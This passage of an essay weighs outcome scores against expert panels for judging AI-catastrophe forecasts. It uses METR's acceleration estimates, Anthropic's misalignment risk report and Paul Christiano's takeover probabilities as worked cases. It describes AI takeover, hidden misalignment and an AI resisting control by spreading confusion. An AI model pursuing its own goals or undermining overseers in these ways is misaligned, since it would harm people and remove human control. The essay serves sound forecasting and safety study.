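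This is close to judging a forecast by the evidence. METR worked out the 1.97 from figures that Anthropic had in August, so later events could not have raised it. METR separately estimated that in October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Grading the August statement against the October estimate would be unfair, because some of the evidence for that estimate did not exist in August.

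Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that anyone who changed their mind a great deal because of METR's findings must have made a mistake earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But a large change doesn't always mean the earlier forecast was a mistake. NASA sharply cut its estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 because it had new observations. METR's findings were also partly new, since they drew on private data. Mowshowitz's better argument is that people inside the companies had been warning publicly about rapid progress for some time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The outcome suggests that this was too low, but whether the forecast was reasonable depends on how much weight those warnings deserved.

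The review also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check a ruling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing in that case, but a favorable review is less convincing when the company could have vetoed a harsh one.

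Anthropic's report helps reviewers by dividing its case about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims that can be disputed separately. But it gives many of the probabilities in words rather than numbers. It describes one severe form of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. One reader might take those words to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% risk of harm, and another 5% and 55%, which leaves about 2.3%. A panel would need the company to state its probability as a number before judging whether it was justified.

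### Paul Christiano's forecast in late 2029

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field reports that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". No scoring rule can grade "high risk", but Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes him as putting the probability at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

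Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people who try to stop them are as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. So a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, but the survivors might not be free to hold a review.

A panel could check now whether his numbers are consistent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if the annual risk is constant, so the two forecasts are consistent.

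By late 2029, the two methods could reach the following conclusions. The comparison is with a skeptic who had given a probability of 1% on the same assumption of full speed.

| What has happened | Judging the outcome | Judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover, development at full speed | 50% scores 0.25, 1% scores 0.0001 | Panel can find either forecast, both or neither reasonable |
| No takeover, governments slowed development | No score for either forecast | Panel can still rule on the risk at full speed |
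| Takeover, development at full speed | 50% scores 0.25, 1% scores 0.98 | Panel could rule if survivors were free to meet |

In the first case, the skeptic gets a far better score but only weak support, because the absence of a takeover had a 99% chance if the skeptic was right and a 50% chance if Christiano was right. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor the skeptic by about two to one, which is not enough to refute Christiano.

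Even the outcome may be in dispute. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting control could spread confusion. Ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis, or whether a government or technology companies were abusing AI. Somebody would also have to decide whether development had continued as fast as possible. So even judging this forecast by its outcome may require a panel.

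A panel judging the evidence would need a file of what people knew in November 2026. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of Christiano's reasons, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Christiano also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both companies' systems. The file should include reasons for doubt too, such as Brinsa's point that progress on tasks with gradable answers may not carry over to open-ended work. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, but the panel would have to ask whether he had evidence that the public lacked.

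If the panel rules that anything from 5% to 30% was justified, then Christiano's 50% was too high and the skeptic's 1% was too low. No outcome could support that conclusion. If the panel instead gives equal weight to 50% and 5%, its estimate would start at 27.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, and fall to 20.5% because no takeover had happened. The 5% forecast would then win under the quadratic rule only because of the outcome. The panel should therefore publish both its final ruling and the ruling it would have given without knowing what happened.

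Christiano's defenders could also say that his warning worked, but they would have to point to something people did in response. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take months and possibly a year. If the companies carried on and governments did nothing, his warning can't explain why no takeover happened. If the companies did slow down, the panel would have to judge how much that lowered the risk.

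One of his forecasts can be judged sooner and more easily. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By November 2027, that forecast will score 0.44 if superintelligence has arrived and 0.11 if it has not, provided development did not slow and people can agree on what counts as superintelligence.

### Judges who share the field's views

The people who know enough to judge forecasts about AI catastrophe often belong to the same community as the forecasters. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. If METR staff were on a panel judging his forecast, a critic could reasonably ask for other judges as well. Rosenberg and colleagues found their worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

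They also found that, in both groups, one of the best indicators of whether people would change their minds about AI was whether their peers did. They think this is probably because people sensibly take a change of mind by peers they trust as a sign that surprising news has come out. Even so, it would make a panel's agreement weaker evidence. If the errors of nine judges have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.8 independent judges.

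Skeptics may share assumptions too. In that study, they tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, so a panel of superforecasters could be as one-sided as a panel of AI safety researchers. Organizers could have each group rule separately and also ask both to rule on forecasts of frequent incidents, where hundreds of outcomes would eventually reveal a large bias. A group that did well on those questions might still be wrong about extinction, but there would be less reason to listen to one that did badly.

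Organizers who can't wait for outcomes, or can't trust one panel, will usually need both methods. The table shows how they might combine them.

| Kind of question | What outcomes can do | What a panel can do | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Survival counts slightly against high forecasts | Rule, and trigger payment, soon after the forecast | Early rulings, plus outcome scores on indicators |
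| Survivable catastrophe | Score the few events that happen, with the logarithmic rule | Estimate how close near misses came | Rulings at first, with more weight on outcomes as events accumulate |
| Frequent lesser incidents | Rank forecasters over hundreds of questions | Decide unclear cases | Outcome scores, which also test the panel |
| Averted risk | Show whether people took the precautions, and score the forecast that assumed them | Rule on the risk if nobody had acted | Two forecasts made in advance, one with the precautions and one without |
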